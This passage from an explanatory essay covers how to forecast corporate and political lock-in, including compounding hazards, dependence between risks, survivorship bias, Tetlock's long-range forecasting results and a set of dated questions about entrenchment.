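0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.912

The company has about a 91% chance of keeping its position for one year, 40% for ten years and 11% until 2050. If AI let it shut out every rival but did not affect the other two threats, its chance of lasting until 2050 would rise to 38%. It would still have about a 4% chance of losing its position each year, so shutting out rivals would not be enough on its own for lock-in.

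A forecast about lock-in should predict whether customers could afford to leave, not whether a company keeps the largest market share. The comparison class should include companies that lost their lead, such as Intel in chip manufacturing, as well as those that still have it.

Multiplying the three chances assumes that the threats are independent, and *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* warns that failure records can't confirm this for hard drives. The assumption is often false for companies. If regulators allow mergers, a dominant company can buy a start-up whose technology threatens it. The FTC accused Meta of doing this with Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost the case.

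Ignoring such links can make a company look less secure than it is. Suppose the government is equally likely to be friendly, which would halve all three hazards, or hostile, which would raise them by half. The average hazards are the same as before, but the company's chance of lasting until 2050 is 19% instead of 11%.

### Common errors

One error is to treat concentration as lock-in. Market share should affect the estimate only to the extent that it makes displacement less likely. Another error is to include only surviving regimes in the comparison class. A class of the 54 regimes still in power in 2010 would contain no endings and imply a hazard of zero, so the class has to include every regime that would have qualified at the start.

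Forecasters also go wrong when they multiply the probabilities of dependent steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose an elected leader can entrench himself only by capturing the courts, then rigging an election, then securing the army's obedience, and each step looks 20% likely on its own. Multiplying gives 0.8%. But captured courts make it easier to rig an election, and an army is more likely to obey a leader whom the courts have declared the winner. If the later steps are 60% and 70% likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, the combined probability is 8.4%, about ten times as high. In Hungary, a single two-thirds majority let Fidesz change both the courts and the election rules.

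The most misleading error may be to treat regional risk as global risk. If ten countries like the imagined autocracy each had an 18% chance that their regime would last 200 years, and their fates were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one regime lasted that long, but only about a one in 22 million chance that all ten did.

The ten outcomes are probably not independent, because all ten rulers could use the same technology. If one of the three scenarios applies to every country, the chance that at least one regime lasts 200 years drops to 37%, and the chance that all ten do rises to almost 3%. Even ten such regimes would not be a single world government, since they could still fight one another.

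### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts is mildly encouraging for forecasts 25 years ahead, but it doesn't cover forecasts 200 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change and which countries would lose territory to a breakaway state. Once the 25 years were up, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

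They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the average scores for the 25-year forecasts:

| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
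| The average rate of change for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists were clearly better than non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. On average, they gave a 72% chance of a country becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years in the cases where this happened, and 9% in the cases where it didn't. They were no better at forecasting border changes, where errors grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons. But both groups were still more accurate than a forecast based on the average rate of change, even though that rate was calculated with data from the following 25 years, which no forecaster could have had.

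These results probably overstate how well people can make long-range forecasts. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and the period turned out to be calm. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts had trouble beating simple base rates when predicting changes of leader, a question closer to whether a regime will survive. A forecaster should therefore have strong reasons for moving far from the base hazard.

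The study also supports averaging many people's forecasts, which was more accurate than most of the individuals, with the largest benefit at 25 years. Forecasters also need to compound yearly risks rather than add them. Adding up a 3% hazard for 24 years gives a regime a 72% chance of falling, when the correct figure is 52%. Most of the forecasters in the study made the opposite mistake and raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer.

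Good scores can also hide a serious misjudgement about a rare disaster. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). A forecaster who has always given lock-in a very low probability will likewise look accurate until it happens.

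Some of the forecasts about nuclear war extend to 2097, so nobody can fully score them yet. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about a more recent tournament, argues that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions. The 20% weight on near lock-in is also closer to an opinion than a prediction.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of permanence

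A regime's fall would disprove a claim that it is permanent, but its survival to any given date cannot confirm the claim. A forecaster also cannot infer permanence from a long record of stability.

Two regimes can start with the same 0.1% yearly hazard and have very different chances of lasting forever. A regime whose hazard stays constant will certainly fall eventually, while one whose hazard shrinks by about a tenth each year has a 99% chance of never falling. Their chances of surviving to 2050 are 98% and 99%, respectively, so an observer who watched both until then would learn almost nothing about which was which.

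Forecasters can instead ask about nearer events that test whether power can still change hands. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not define "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was easy to check, and slightly too high. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and the statistics needed to check a forecast sometimes no longer existed when it came due.

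The five questions below each have a date and a source for the answer:

| Question | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will President Bukele's party hold fewer than 40 of the 60 seats in El Salvador's legislature? | 31 December 2027 | Official seat count |
| Will Venezuela's president be someone who won an election held after 2026 as an opponent of the ruling party? | 31 December 2028 | Results published for each polling station |
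| Will any developer other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have had the top score on Epoch AI's index since the start of 2027? | 31 December 2029 | Epoch AI's published scores |
| Will Nvidia's share of AI chip sales by value be below 60%? | First quarter of 2030 | The data series that gave 83% for early 2026, or company accounts if it has ended |
| Of the 35 countries that V-Dem classed as closed autocracies in 2025, leaving out Bangladesh, will at least five be democracies? | 31 December 2035 | V-Dem's data for 2035 |

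A "yes" to any of these questions would be evidence against entrenchment, but a "no" is harder to interpret, because it could just mean that Bukele is still popular or that Nvidia still makes the best chips. Forecasters should therefore record in advance how far each answer would change their estimates.

The question about closed autocracies is the most useful test of a base hazard because it covers 34 countries at once. If unbroken spells of autocracy keep ending at the rate they have since 1946, seven to nine of these countries would become democracies by the end of 2035, though some might then relapse. If fewer than three were democracies by then, chance alone would be unlikely to explain it, and forecasters should lower the hazard they use. They would still have to work out whether AI was the reason.
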